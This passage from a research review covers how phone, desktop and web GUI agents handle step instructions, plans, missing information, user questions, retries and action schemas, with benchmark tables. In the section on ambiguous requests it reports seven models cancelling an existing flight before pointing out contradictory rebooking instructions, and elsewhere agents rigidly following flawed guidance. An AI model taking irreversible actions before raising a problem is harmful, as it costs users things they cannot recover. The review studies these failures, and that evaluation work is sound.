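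Most of the later evidence comes from AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks. According to *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), which introduced the dataset, annotators wrote a goal, such as adding an alarm for 6 a.m. on Saturdays, then carried out the task and wrote a short instruction for each action.

*UI-AGILE* (2025) describes the two usual tests. In AndroidControl-Low, the agent receives the instruction for the current step. In AndroidControl-High, it receives the goal and has to work out the next action itself. The score is the share of steps on which the agent chooses the correct action. The table shows some of the results that *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) collected or measured, along with one from *ScaleTrack* (2025).

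| Agent | With step instructions | With the goal only |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 91.8% | 74.4% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 90.2% | 69.2% |
| Aguvis-7B | 89.4% | 54.2% |
| ScaleTrack | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-7B | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| GUI-JEPA | 84.1% | 61.0% |

Every agent does better with step instructions, by 9 to 35 percentage points. Comparisons between rows are risky because the studies used different rules for matching actions and different parts of the dataset. Some of the goal-only tests also revealed some of the steps. *ScaleTrack* reports that earlier work used the step instructions to describe the actions taken so far, which showed the agent how the annotator had approached the task.

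The GUI-JEPA result is a cleaner comparison because one model was scored on both tests under the same rules, and the gap was 23 points. Wang, Jing and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately for each test and found a gap of 20 points.

Even these gaps probably overstate how much the steps help an agent understand the task. A goal often allows several reasonable next actions, such as opening the clock from its icon or searching for it, but the dataset records only the one the annotator chose, and the step instruction reveals it. Faults in the benchmark also lower the goal-only scores. After Leung and colleagues corrected the harder tasks and their scoring, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 75.3% on them, almost as much as one with 235 billion.

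The kind of instruction used in training also affects accuracy. GUI-JEPA has a component that chooses the words to type. When Wang, Jing and colleagues trained it on step instructions, the agent chose the right text for 13.5% of typing actions in the goal-only test. Training the component on goals instead raised this to 52.5%. A step usually quotes the words to type, while a goal includes them in a longer sentence, so a component trained only on steps is rarely trained to find them in longer text.

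### From correct steps to completed tasks

An agent that gets 90% of steps right may still fail a large share of tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then the agent completes a task of n steps without a mistake with probability

pⁿ

AndroidControl's test tasks average about 5.5 steps. For a five-step task, UI-TARS-7B's 91.8% would become 65%, and its 74.4% would become 23%.

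The real rate could be higher or lower. AndroidControl shows the agent a recorded screen and the correct history at each step, so a mistake never affects the next screen as it would on a real phone. *GUI-Libra* (2026) adds that recorded tests give credit for only one action per step, even when others would work, and concludes that step scores can be an unreliable guide to success on live software.

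But live software also lets the agent go back and correct mistakes. The models in *UItron* (2025) consistently completed more tasks on live Chinese phone apps than in the recorded test, where any wrong step failed the whole task. *OpenCUA* (2025) found a clear positive correlation between step scores and live task success. Its live tasks were limited to 15 steps, which left few for recovering from mistakes, and its recorded test accepted more than one action at some steps. Step scores are therefore useful for comparing agents, but a poor estimate of how many tasks an agent will finish.

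AgentCPM-GUI got 90.2% of AndroidControl's steps right when given step instructions and 69.2% when given goals, but it completed only about 10% of whole tasks in *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated phone apps. It reached the 50-step limit in 242 runs, all of which failed. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and apps, so longer sequences can't explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 4.7, the best agent in the APPSim-Bench study, completed 50.27% of tasks.

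### Plans from web searches and correct solutions

The steps in AndroidControl come from people who have already done the task, so its results don't show where an agent would get steps for a new task. Hsiung, Chen and colleagues at Amazon compared two sources of steps in *PGGA* (Plan-Grounded GUI Agent, 2026). They recorded 57 tasks in an iPhone's settings, such as changing the language. The tasks took an average of 4.2 steps and went three to five menu levels deep.

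In the first version, the agent received only the task. In the second, it also received a plan that GPT-5.4 wrote after looking at the starting screen and searching the web. In the third, it received an "expert" plan, which a language model wrote from the recorded correct actions. Hsiung and colleagues tested GTA1-7B, an existing GUI model; ShowUI-2B, a smaller one; and PGGA-2B, a version of ShowUI-2B that they trained to follow plans. The table shows how many of the 57 tasks each model completed.

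| Model | Task only | Plan from web search | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GTA1-7B | 0 | 17 | 26 |
| PGGA-2B | 4 | 11 | 31 |

The plans helped two of the models a lot but hardly helped ShowUI-2B. A small model apparently has to learn how to use a plan. It has to identify the current step, match the words to something on the screen, and avoid confusing similar options such as "DD/MM/YYYY" and "DD-MM-YYYY".

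With expert plans, GTA1-7B chose the right type of action 99.6% of the time but the right screen element only 83.0% of the time, so its remaining failures were mostly taps on the wrong element. PGGA-2B completed 88.4% of individual steps. At that rate, the formula above predicts that it would complete about 59% of tasks, close to the actual 54%.

Hsiung and colleagues describe the expert plans as an upper bound, because they come from the answer. The web plans show what a user might get, and with them the two best models swapped places. PGGA-2B completed slightly more steps than GTA1-7B (68.0% against 65.1%) but fewer tasks. Hsiung and colleagues think their model, PGGA-2B, follows plans too literally, so a missing or misplaced step can make it fail, while GTA1-7B can ignore or repair some of the errors. The scores are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that GTA1-7B's mistakes were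 concentrated in fewer tasks.

The study covers one phone and 57 tasks, so it can't establish how well web plans work in general. Explicit steps probably work especially well for settings menus, since these are much the same for every user and instructions for them are easy to find online.

### Steps from a human demonstration

A person who can do the task could also record it once for the agent. Li, Hultquist and colleagues at Microsoft built Instruction Agent to work from such a recording. Their software captures each click and keystroke, with screenshots before and after. GPT-4o then turns each action into a sentence that describes the target, its location and what the action should do.

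When the agent carries out a step, one model finds the target on the screen and another writes the code for the action. A "verifier" compares the screen before and after the action. If the step seems to have failed, a "backtracker" tries to return to the earlier screen so that the agent can try again.

Li, Hultquist and colleagues tested Instruction Agent on 20 tasks, chosen at random from the 130 OSWorld tasks that three leading open-source agents had all failed. It completed 12 of them, or 60%. The three baselines score 0% only because the researchers chose tasks they had failed. Some of those agents would probably complete a few of the tasks on another try, since OSWorld results vary so much between runs. They also didn't receive the demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show that Instruction Agent uses steps better than other agents would.

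Because the steps come from a demonstration, they also include many of the decisions the agent would otherwise have to make. In the published example, the agent has to save several researchers' websites as bookmarks. The 21 steps name each researcher, specify which link to click and give the name of the new bookmark folder. The agent still has to find these things on the screen, but it doesn't have to decide which researchers or pages the user wants. That may be exactly what someone needs for a task they repeat often, but if they only need to do the task once, they will already have done it by recording the demonstration.

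Removing the backtracker reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 9, and removing the verifier as well reduced it to 8. Even with steps from a successful run, five tasks needed at least one retry, and in two of them a wrong action had changed the screen enough that the agent had to restore it first.

Many failures came from the agent clicking in the wrong place despite a detailed description. In others, the verifier misjudged whether a step had worked, or the agent couldn't get back to the earlier screen. Li, Hultquist and colleagues report that adding the expected outcome to each step considerably reduced the verifier's mistakes. For example, "click the Windows Start icon" became an instruction to click the icon to open the Start menu, which gave the verifier an outcome to check.

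### Missing, merged and outdated steps

Steps from a manual or an old recording may have gaps or describe an outdated version of the software. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such flaws with a benchmark called MIRAGE, which keeps the goal of each task clear and alters only the accompanying guidance or the environment. Part of the benchmark uses 450 tasks from WebArena, with guidance taken from human demonstrations. The table shows the success rate of a GPT-4o agent on four kinds of website.

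| Guidance | Reddit-style forum | Shop | Shop administration | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete steps | 86.7% | 62.1% | 43.8% | 57.3% |
| Interface changed since the steps were written | 56.2% | 53.6% | 35.7% | 40.6% |
| Several steps merged into one | 41.0% | 42.9% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| Some steps missing | 37.1% | 38.6% | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| Steps retold as loose narrative | 35.2% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
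| Correct steps, but pages respond late | 35.2% | 37.1% | 18.8% | 30.2% |
| No guidance | 11.4% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 26.0% |

Merging steps more than halved the success rate on the forum, although the merged text was supposed to cover the same actions. This is good evidence that condensed steps can cause failures even when the goal is clear. Interface changes did the least harm on all four sites, probably because a renamed button is often still recognisable. Late responses hurt a lot even though the steps were correct. They would presumably also hurt an agent with no steps, but the study has no figure for that.

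In this table, flawed guidance was always better than none, but it can be worse. When Fu and colleagues removed half of the forum steps at random, the agent sometimes did worse than with no steps. In a simulated village, GPT-4o mini reached its destination in 32% of runs without directions, 24% with directions that were outdated because the village had changed, and 19% with directions containing errors.

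Some agents noticed the problem and still followed the guidance. In a cooking task, an agent was instructed to harvest corn on the farm, but the corn wasn't ripe. It found corn for sale in the shop but declined to buy it because the guide specified the farm. Similarly, if a menu entry has moved, a GUI agent could reach the right setting and reject it because the steps put it somewhere else.

Warning the agent that the guidance might be wrong had mixed effects. With a warning and an example of how to recover, success rose from 48% to 60% in cooking tasks where stored ingredients had gone missing. But it fell from 22% to 16% in navigation tasks where the directions gave the wrong distances, and from 65% to 58% in cooking tasks where the guidance was perfect, because the agent began to doubt correct instructions. Explaining in the relevant step how to handle a specific problem, such as unripe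 corn, might work better than a general warning, but the writer would have to anticipate the problem.

### Plans from the agent's own runs

An agent can also write its own steps. In their reliability study, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on OSWorld to see whether an agent would become more consistent if it stopped choosing a new approach on every run.

In the first experiment, three smaller models each wrote a numbered plan from the task and the starting screenshot, then reused it in every run. The models also generated text without randomness. Compared with ordinary runs, Pass^3 rose from 0.125 to 0.188 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.169 for UI-TARS-1.5, and was almost unchanged for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.222 and 0.219).

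Most of OpenCUA's gain came from removing randomness, which had already raised its score to 0.180 without a plan. Adding the plan lowered UI-TARS-1.5's score from 0.205 to 0.169, but it helped Qwen3-VL-8B recover what it had lost when the researchers removed randomness. The plan's benefit was small and inconsistent, which isn't surprising because the starting screenshot doesn't show the menus and dialogs that come later. A plan based on that screenshot has to guess what they contain, and reusing the plan repeats any wrong guesses.

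In the second experiment, the agents started with the clarified instructions and attempted each task several times. A model then compared the successful and failed runs and wrote a list of things to do, a list of things to avoid and a step-by-step plan. After another set of runs, the model revised this guidance. The table shows Pass^3 at each stage.

| Model | Clarified goal only | With plan from earlier runs | With revised plan |
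|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.618 | 0.651 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.673 | 0.632 | 0.662 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.382 | 0.435 | 0.424 |

Clarifying the goal raised GPT-5's Pass^3 by 0.122, while two rounds of planning raised it by 0.075. Kimi gained more from its first plan (0.053) than from the clarified goal (0.025). Kimi often had the right approach but carried it out inconsistently, so it makes sense that a successful example helped.

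Claude got worse after the first plan, with a significant net loss of 15 reliable tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude tends to solve tasks with code. Code can change files without changing the screen, so the model that compared the runs may have missed what Claude did and written incomplete advice.

However, the researchers gave Claude no plan for tasks on which every earlier run had succeeded. If they calculated Pass^3 from those same runs, then Claude had no plan for any of the tasks that stopped being reliable. The plans could still have done harm by preventing other tasks from becoming reliable, since such gains would normally offset chance losses. A fresh set of runs without any plans would have shown how much of the drop the plans caused.

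The procedure also relied on the evaluator to identify which runs had succeeded. A company testing its own software may know this, but a user whose agent has booked two hotels may not know which booking was right until they arrive.

### Turning steps back into goals

Training data for GUI agents sometimes needs the opposite kind of rewriting, from recorded actions to an instruction. In *DeskForge* (2026), Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues created a desktop environment in which a program explores applications by clicking on things and records what happens. The program isn't given a task, so each recording has an action and a result but no instruction.

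A language model drafts an instruction from the screens before and after a click. Given a second prompt, it then rewrites the draft as a goal, without words such as "click", "tap" and "press".

| Draft | Rewritten goal |
|---|---|
| Click the Add button | Start adding a new transaction. |
| Click Yes | Confirm enabling screen-reader support. |
| Click Show list | Switch the file manager to list view. |

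The rewritten goal must still identify a single target on the screen and require only one action. In the first example, a model given the draft goal could find the button by looking for the word "Add". With the rewritten goal, it has to learn what the button is for. This is presumably closer to what users ask, since people tend to describe what they want done. Rewriting is also safer here than for a live task, because the recorded click stays attached to the goal as the correct answer.

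Gurbuz and colleagues trained four models on 200,000 of these examples, then paired each with a separate planning model that chose the actions and described their targets. All four completed more tasks after training. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, went from 31 to 50 of 119 tasks on one set of web applications and from 3 to 15 of 100 on another. The study did not include a model trained on the original "click" instructions, so the gain may come mainly from practice at finding things on crowded screens.

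## Asking the user and retrying with feedback

Anyone who rewrites an instruction or plans its steps needs a source for the details they add, such as an evaluator's code, a recorded demonstration or a help page. Sometimes no such source exists. If a user asks for a hamburger meal, only the user knows which burger they want, so a model that makes the request more specific has to guess.

Other gaps appear only when the agent reaches a particular screen. *Navi-plus* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone ordering oil paint who specifies the colours and sizes but forgets the delivery method, because they don't know the shop's ordering process. A model that sees only the request and the starting screen has little reason to add a delivery method. The agent discovers the gap at the checkout, where it can choose for the user or ask.

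In AM-Bench, agents asked for information in fewer than a third of runs even when the goal was missing. Nobody answered them, so the benchmark could only estimate how much answers would have helped. Several other studies have answered agents' questions.

### Four levels of clarity in AmbiBench

*AmbiBench*, published in February 2026, has 240 tasks in 25 phone apps. Its developers first listed what the user wants as separate requirements, then wrote instructions that reveal varying numbers of them. In one example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's, with a medium Coke Zero and no ice.

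| Level | What the instruction contains | Instruction for the McDonald's order |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Every requirement and the steps | Open the app, go to the menu page, search for the meal, select each option in turn, add it to the cart and pay |
| Standard | Every requirement but no steps | Order the meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
| Incomplete | The main item, with some options missing | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app." |
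| Ambiguous | Only a general category | "Order a hamburger meal." |

The last level is largely a case of missing information, since "order a hamburger meal" has a plain meaning but doesn't settle which meal.

GPT-5 played the user. It answered questions about missing requirements and expressed no preference about anything else. If the instruction was already complete, or the agent asked about an individual click, GPT-5 told it to decide for itself.

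The developers also made the hidden requirements differ from the app's defaults, so an agent can't pass by leaving the options alone. For instance, if the app selects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero.

A language-model evaluator calculated seven measures:

- Task success is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement.
- Requirement coverage is the share of a task's requirements that the agent met, averaged over tasks.
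- The key-step rate is the share of the important steps in a reference solution that the agent took in the right order.
- The redundancy rate is the share of actions that did nothing useful, such as correcting a wrong click or going round in a loop.
- The stopping-error rate is the share of tasks in which the agent stopped too early or continued after reaching the goal.
- The valid-question rate is the share of questions that broke none of four rules. The agent must not ask for something it already knows, ask about something outside the user's requirements, demand a choice without presenting the options, or seek approval for a trivial click.
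- Information gain is the share of the missing requirements that the agent obtained through valid questions.

The table shows the averages for seven agents. A dash means that the agent had no way to ask.

| Agent | Task success | Coverage | Key steps | Redundancy | Stopping errors | Valid questions | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy (GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash) | 40.4% | 48.7% | 56.7% | 2.0% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 17.7% |
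| AutoGLM | 35.4% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 28.0% | 54.2% | – | – |
| Fairy (GPT-4o and UI-TARS-7B) | 29.2% | 31.6% | 52.5% | 7.4% | 64.2% | 68.6% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 50.1% | 4.3% | 72.1% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 20.4% | 33.8% | 52.5% | 1.3% | 80.4% | – | – |
| AppAgent | 10.8% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 72.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.0% | 17.6% | 36.1% | 53.5% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 2.4% |

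AutoGLM completed 65.2% of Detailed tasks but none of the Ambiguous ones, and Mobile-Agent-v2 also fell to zero. Fairy with Gemini 3 Flash followed detailed instructions less well than AutoGLM, with a key-step rate of 66.7% against 81.3%, but it could ask questions and completed 26.2% of Incomplete tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable with AutoGLM's zero on Ambiguous tasks, because an Incomplete instruction at least names the main item.

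The developers then reran the Incomplete tasks that Fairy had completed, this time without letting it ask the user questions. Success fell from 100% to zero, and coverage fell to 23.8%. Success could only fall, since Fairy had already completed every task in the test, and there were at most 28 tasks, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

Guessing probably does less harm in ordinary use than these zeros suggest. Many people who order a meal want the standard drink, so an agent that accepts the default will often be right. In *AmbiBench*, the default is always wrong when the instruction leaves the choice open. The right choice can also be hard to guess, since few people would expect someone who asks for a hamburger to want fish.

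Qwen3-VL could ask the user questions, but its questions obtained only 2.4% of the missing information. The developers describe most of the agents as polite but lazy, meaning they asked good questions but far too few. They also see a trade-off, because Fairy obtained more information but asked more invalid questions. The evidence for this trade-off is weak, since the version of Fairy with UI-TARS had the lowest valid-question rate and also obtained little information.

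### Partial scores without completed tasks

Some agents met many of the requirements of Incomplete and Ambiguous tasks without completing any of the tasks. If every task has five requirements and an agent misses one hidden preference of the same kind each time, its coverage is 80% but its task success is zero. On the McDonald's order, an agent that buys the right meal with the wrong drink and ice still meets one of the three requirements.

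This partial credit can change the ranking of agents. Mobile-Agent-v2 had much higher coverage than UI-TARS (33.8% against 24.6%) but completed slightly fewer tasks. Coverage exceeded task success by 13 to 17 percentage points for the three agents that couldn't ask the user, and by 2 to 8 points for the four that could. Agents that can't ask may be filling in the likely details and missing the unlikely ones, which would explain their larger gap.

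The scoring rule may add to the difference. The evaluator counts a requirement as met if there is evidence for it at any point in the run, so an agent could apparently get credit for an option it selected and later changed. Still, the evaluator's verdicts on requirements agreed closely with those of three experts who checked 100 runs.

Coverage helps identify what an agent missed, but a user who can't drink sugar gets little benefit from an order that is two-thirds right but contains sugar.

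### Training an agent to ask

Cheng, Huang and colleagues created training examples for *Navi-plus* from recorded phone and web tasks. One language model described each recorded step. Another then separated steps that involve a choice, such as selecting a size, from those that any version of the task would need, such as closing a window. It removed the information needed to make one choice from the instruction, then wrote a question the agent might ask and the user's answer.

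Cheng, Huang and colleagues then trained two models, SpiritSight-Agent-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with "ask" as an additional action. The agent is supposed to ask at the step where it needs the missing information, but a sensible agent might ask earlier. Ordinary scoring would treat the early question as a mistake, so the researchers accepted questions at or before the expected step. If the agent asked early, they added the question and answer to its context and had it predict the action again.

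The table shows results on AndroidControl tasks, with one choice removed. Each cell gives the share of correct steps, then the share of tasks in which every step was correct.

| Test | SpiritSight-Agent-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 67.6%, 24.2% | 55.4%, 10.0% |
| Information removed, no questions | 59.6%, 16.7% | 51.3%, 8.7% |
| Questions, ordinary scoring | 62.5%, 18.7% | 52.6%, 9.5% |
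| Questions, early ones accepted | 67.2%, 23.1% | 55.1%, 10.6% |

SpiritSight and Qwen both recovered more than 99% of their original step success when early questions were accepted. Precision, the share of the agent's questions that came at an acceptable time, was 0.935 for SpiritSight and 0.947 for Qwen. Their questions scored 0.807 and 0.832 for similarity in meaning to the ones in the dataset, where 1 means identical.

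The timing was less impressive by another measure, F1, which was 0.603 for SpiritSight and 0.585 for Qwen. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of expected questions that the agent asked:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for R gives a recall of about 0.45 for SpiritSight and 0.42 for Qwen. The ordinary scoring implies the same recall, which suggests that when early questions were accepted, they were no longer counted as mistakes but still weren't counted as hits. So some of the questions counted as missing were probably asked early.

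Even so, accuracy after the expected question recovered completely, which is odd because the agents asked at exactly that point in fewer than half of cases. A likely explanation is that the recorded history included the question and answer whether or not the agent had asked. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence that answers help than it is that these agents would get them on a live phone. The answer was also prepared in advance, so a badly chosen question could still have produced the right information.

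Without questions, removing two choices lowered SpiritSight's task success on AndroidControl from 24.2% to 12.4%. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, removing one choice lowered its success from 8.8% to 2.1%. The experiments with questions removed only one choice, so they don't show whether the agents would keep asking until they had everything they needed.

### Handing over uncertain steps

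An agent can also get help from a person without asking a question. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a phone agent to give a confidence score from 1 to 5 with every action. If the score is below a chosen threshold, a person or a stronger model takes over that step, and the agent then continues. The agent works alone at a low threshold and gets help at every step at the highest.

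To create the training data, GPT-4o evaluated each step taken by an existing agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B. It chose its own action, compared it with the agent's, and scored the agent's choice. In one shopping task, the agent tried to scroll when it should have clicked the filter button. GPT-4o gave such steps low scores and substituted its own action so that the task could continue. Cheng, Wu and colleagues then checked the records and trained the agent to predict both the action and the score.

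*OS-Kairos* tested its agent on real phones with 50 instructions. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed 26% on its own and GPT-4o completed 36%. The *OS-Kairos* agent completed 32% when GPT-4o took over the uncertain steps and 70% when a person did, so the quality of the help mattered a great deal. The 70% is a combined result for the agent and the person, so it doesn't measure what the agent could do alone.

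Cheng, Wu and colleagues report that the agent's requests for help on recorded tasks had a precision above 70%, so up to three in ten may have been unnecessary. A user might tolerate that in a long task, but probably not in one they could do themselves in ten seconds.

Confidence in an action is also different from certainty about what the user wants, so an agent may click the button it intended to and still order the wrong drink. GPT-4o scored the training steps from the instruction and the screen, so its scores couldn't account for unstated preferences. The method should work well when the agent can't find the filter button, and less well when a request has two equally plausible meanings and the agent identifies only one.

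### Recognising ambiguous action requests

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents notice when they should hold back. The benchmark uses software tools instead of screens and has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single respect that makes acting unjustified, so the agent should ask or refuse. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it makes the right decision on both tasks, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

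One of the eight categories covers ambiguous action requests, such as "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. Across 17 models, both decisions were correct in an average of about 39% of these pairs, ranging from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5. The average was higher, about 51%, for requests that lacked a necessary detail, such as which patient's record to send. A missing detail may be easier to notice than an ambiguous word.

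Agents failed on ambiguous requests mostly because they acted when they should have asked the user. Their accuracy was 37 percentage points higher on the clear tasks than on the ambiguous ones. A model's overall score was a poor predictor of its score on ambiguous requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average across all categories, 59.5%, but scored only 33.3% on ambiguous requests. The ambiguous category has about 30 pairs and each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few points mean little.

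The models were about as cautious when a task would change data as when it wouldn't. Among tasks that called for restraint, across all categories, they declined or asked in 63.0% of those that involved changing data and 62.0% of those that only required a report. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding agents, which took little account of how much damage a mistake could do.

To prevent harm, an agent also has to ask before it acts. In a task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models cancelled the existing flight before they pointed out the problem. Liu and colleagues gave credit for refusals as well as questions and did not answer the agents' questions, so their results show how often agents recognise a problem but not how often a conversation would solve it.

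### Retrying OSWorld tasks

An agent can also act without asking and let the user correct it afterward. In their April 2026 reliability study, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries on each OSWorld task and compared two kinds of message after a failure. One said only that the agent had failed and should try again. The other added two to four sentences from a simulated user about what was wrong, but no step-by-step instructions.

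The table also includes results for a single attempt with the original instructions and with the clarified ones. Each cell gives Pass^1, then Pass^3. With retries, a run counts as a success if the agent passes on any attempt in that run.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one attempt | 0.576, 0.454 | 0.702, 0.612 | 0.508, 0.357 |
| Clarified instruction, one attempt | 0.681, 0.576 | 0.731, 0.673 | 0.555, 0.382 |
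| Retries after a bare failure signal | 0.645, 0.557 | 0.732, 0.668 | 0.623, 0.496 |
| Retries with specific feedback | 0.730, 0.632 | 0.774, 0.706 | 0.727, 0.634 |

Specific feedback produced the highest scores for all three models. It helped Kimi most, with a net gain of 100 reliable tasks out of 361, compared with 68 for GPT-5 and 34 for Claude. But between 42% and 53% of the improvement in Pass^1 also appeared when the agents were told only that they had failed, without a reason.

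The clarified instructions did better than bare retries for GPT-5, about as well for Claude, and worse for Kimi. Kimi's result fits its inconsistent execution, because extra attempts can make up for inconsistency better than a clearer goal can.

Three examples show what the feedback contained.

One instruction was to make Times New Roman the default font, which could reasonably have meant the default for the open document or for the whole program. GPT-5 changed the open document's default style. The simulated user then explained that the program's global default should change, and GPT-5 found the setting and passed on its first retry.

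In one task, the instruction was to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off dimming, but the evaluator checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The feedback named that setting and the value it needed, and Claude entered them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues present the instruction as ambiguous, but Claude's first attempt seems to have done what the user asked. The evaluator was probably at fault, and the feedback led Claude to satisfy it.

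**"Note".** In the slide task from the first section, the agent, Kimi, made the background purple as asked but added a comment instead of speaker notes. The simulated user said the background was correct and told Kimi to click the notes pane and type the text there. A short question before the first attempt could have clarified what "note" meant.

The simulated user had information about what the evaluator checked, as GPT-5 did when it rewrote the instructions. The simulated user's feedback on the font gave the name of a configuration file and the value it should contain. Real users would often give vaguer feedback. They might notice only that the next document opened in the wrong font, perhaps a week later. The agent would also get no automatic failure signal at the end of each attempt.

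Retries also take more runs, up to six attempts instead of one. Both kinds of message allowed the same number of retries, so comparing them is fair, but the retrying agent gets more chances than the agent given clarified instructions. A retry also may not undo the changes made in an earlier attempt. Kimi's purple background was still there when it added the speaker note, which saved it some work. But an agent that has sent money to the wrong account may not be able to get it back, even after it learns of the mistake from feedback.

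### The costs of asking, guessing and rewriting

Suppose an agent has a probability p of guessing correctly, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs q in time and annoyance. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

q < (1 − p) × L

If an agent is 95% sure of the recipient of a $2,000 payment that can't be recovered, the expected loss from sending it is $100, so the agent should ask first. If it is equally sure which font the user wants, it should probably go ahead, because the user can change the font back in a few seconds. Users also lose patience, so the tenth question annoys them more than the first.

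The costs depend on whether anyone is there to answer:

| Choice | Unattended test | Work for a person who is present |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The run may wait until morning | Usually a few seconds, if the question is clear and offers options |
| Guess | A false alarm takes time to investigate, and a false pass can hide a defect | The person may notice and correct it, unless the action is irreversible |
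| Rewrite beforehand | One edit can serve hundreds of runs | Writing out every preference may take longer than the task |
| Retry with feedback | Needs a reliable automatic check and a way to restore the starting state | The person has to inspect each result and explain what is wrong |

Rewriting therefore suits tests better than personal errands. A tester only has to find out once which account a test should use, and can then add it to the test data. A person ordering dinner would rather answer one question about the drink than write a specification, and may not know the choices until the agent presents them.

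Questions can still help in an unattended test if nobody has to answer them immediately. When a test step is unclear, the agent can record the question and the screen it had reached, mark the case as undecided, and move on. The tester can then answer by correcting the step, so the agent doesn't ask again on the next run. This delay is acceptable in a test environment, where an unfinished case does little harm, but an agent halfway through changing someone's flight can't wait until morning for an answer.

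## Limiting and checking an agent's actions

Developers can prevent illegal actions by changing the harness as well as by rewording instructions. WeChat Pay's rewriting rules added "(Use numeric keyboard)" to the step for entering a payment password, to stop the agent from entering it the wrong way. The developers could instead have made the harness offer only the function for using the keypad while the keypad was open. The agent would then have been unable to make that mistake, however the step was worded.

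### Action schemas and output constraints

An action schema defines the actions an agent may take and the arguments each one needs. *LLaDA-UI* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the actions available to its GUI agent. On a phone, these include Click, which takes a pair of coordinates, Type, which takes text, and LaunchApp, which takes the name of an app.

The simplest way to use a schema is to put it in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. With constrained output, the software enforces the schema as the model writes, by blocking any token that would break it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this as masking. The harness can also validate the finished action before executing it, for example by checking that the button is still on the screen, and can check the effect afterward.

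The table applies these methods to the personal-information form from the first section.

| Mistake | Constrained output | Validation before execution | Check of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a function that doesn't exist | Prevents it | Catches it | Not needed |
| Typing into a "Surname" box that doesn't exist | Prevents it only if the schema lists the boxes on the current screen | Catches it | Not needed |
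| Typing the identity number into the name box | No help | Needs a rule about what belongs in the box | Needs the correct value for comparison |
| Pressing Submit without ticking the checkbox | No help | Needs a rule about the form | Catches it if the form doesn't advance |
| Stopping without pressing Submit | No help | Needs a rule about when the task is finished | Catches it if the check looks for the confirmation page |

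A general schema can prevent many illegal actions, but catching the other mistakes requires knowing what should happen. That knowledge has to come from the instruction, the test case or someone who knows the app.

Whether a mistake is illegal also depends on the schema. If an agent selects buttons by their identifiers, choosing a missing button is illegal. If it clicks by coordinates, almost any click is legal, even one on an empty part of the screen.

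### Valid actions in failed runs

In September 2026, Gu and colleagues reported how often an intermediate version of LLaDA-UI followed its schema on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android apps. Across 116 tasks, the model produced 1,849 responses, of which 98.59% met the schema. In all 1,457 actions with coordinates, the coordinates were within the permitted range. The model still completed only 60 tasks, or 51.7%.

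Only 26 responses broke the schema, so at least 30 of the 56 failed tasks involved no format error.

The agent exactly repeated an action in 26.70% of steps in failed runs, compared with 5.41% in successful runs. Gu and colleagues think that long runs often fail because the agent can't get out of an unproductive screen. But some of the repetition may result from an earlier mistake, since an agent that has clicked the wrong place may keep clicking when nothing happens. Failed runs also gave the agent more time to repeat itself. From the published totals, they averaged about 21 steps, compared with about 11 for successful runs.

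A harness could stop an agent after several identical actions with no change on the screen. This would be safer than refusing all repeated actions, which would prevent the agent from scrolling twice down a long page.

Some failures come from the way the model generates text. When Gu and colleagues turned off a setting that let the model end its response early, task success rose from about 43% to 53% with the same prompt. They suspect that early endings had cut off some actions before the harness could read them.

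### Tool descriptions and strict output

*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, September 2026) compared better descriptions with output constraints on a programming task rather than a GUI task. Llama-3.1-8B had to solve 100 problems and could use one tool, run_tests, to test its code.

The model often tried to call the function it was supposed to write. In a problem about password strength, for instance, it called check_password_strength as if it were already a tool. Wang and Sang call these "wrong-tool calls", which are illegal actions in this report's terms because the harness offered only run_tests.

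| Version | Problems with wrong-tool calls, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Short tool description | 23 |
| Richer description, with a warning and an example | 22 |
| Short description, with a prompt to reason first | 59 |
| Official template for tool calls | 22 |
| Official template with strict output | 0 |

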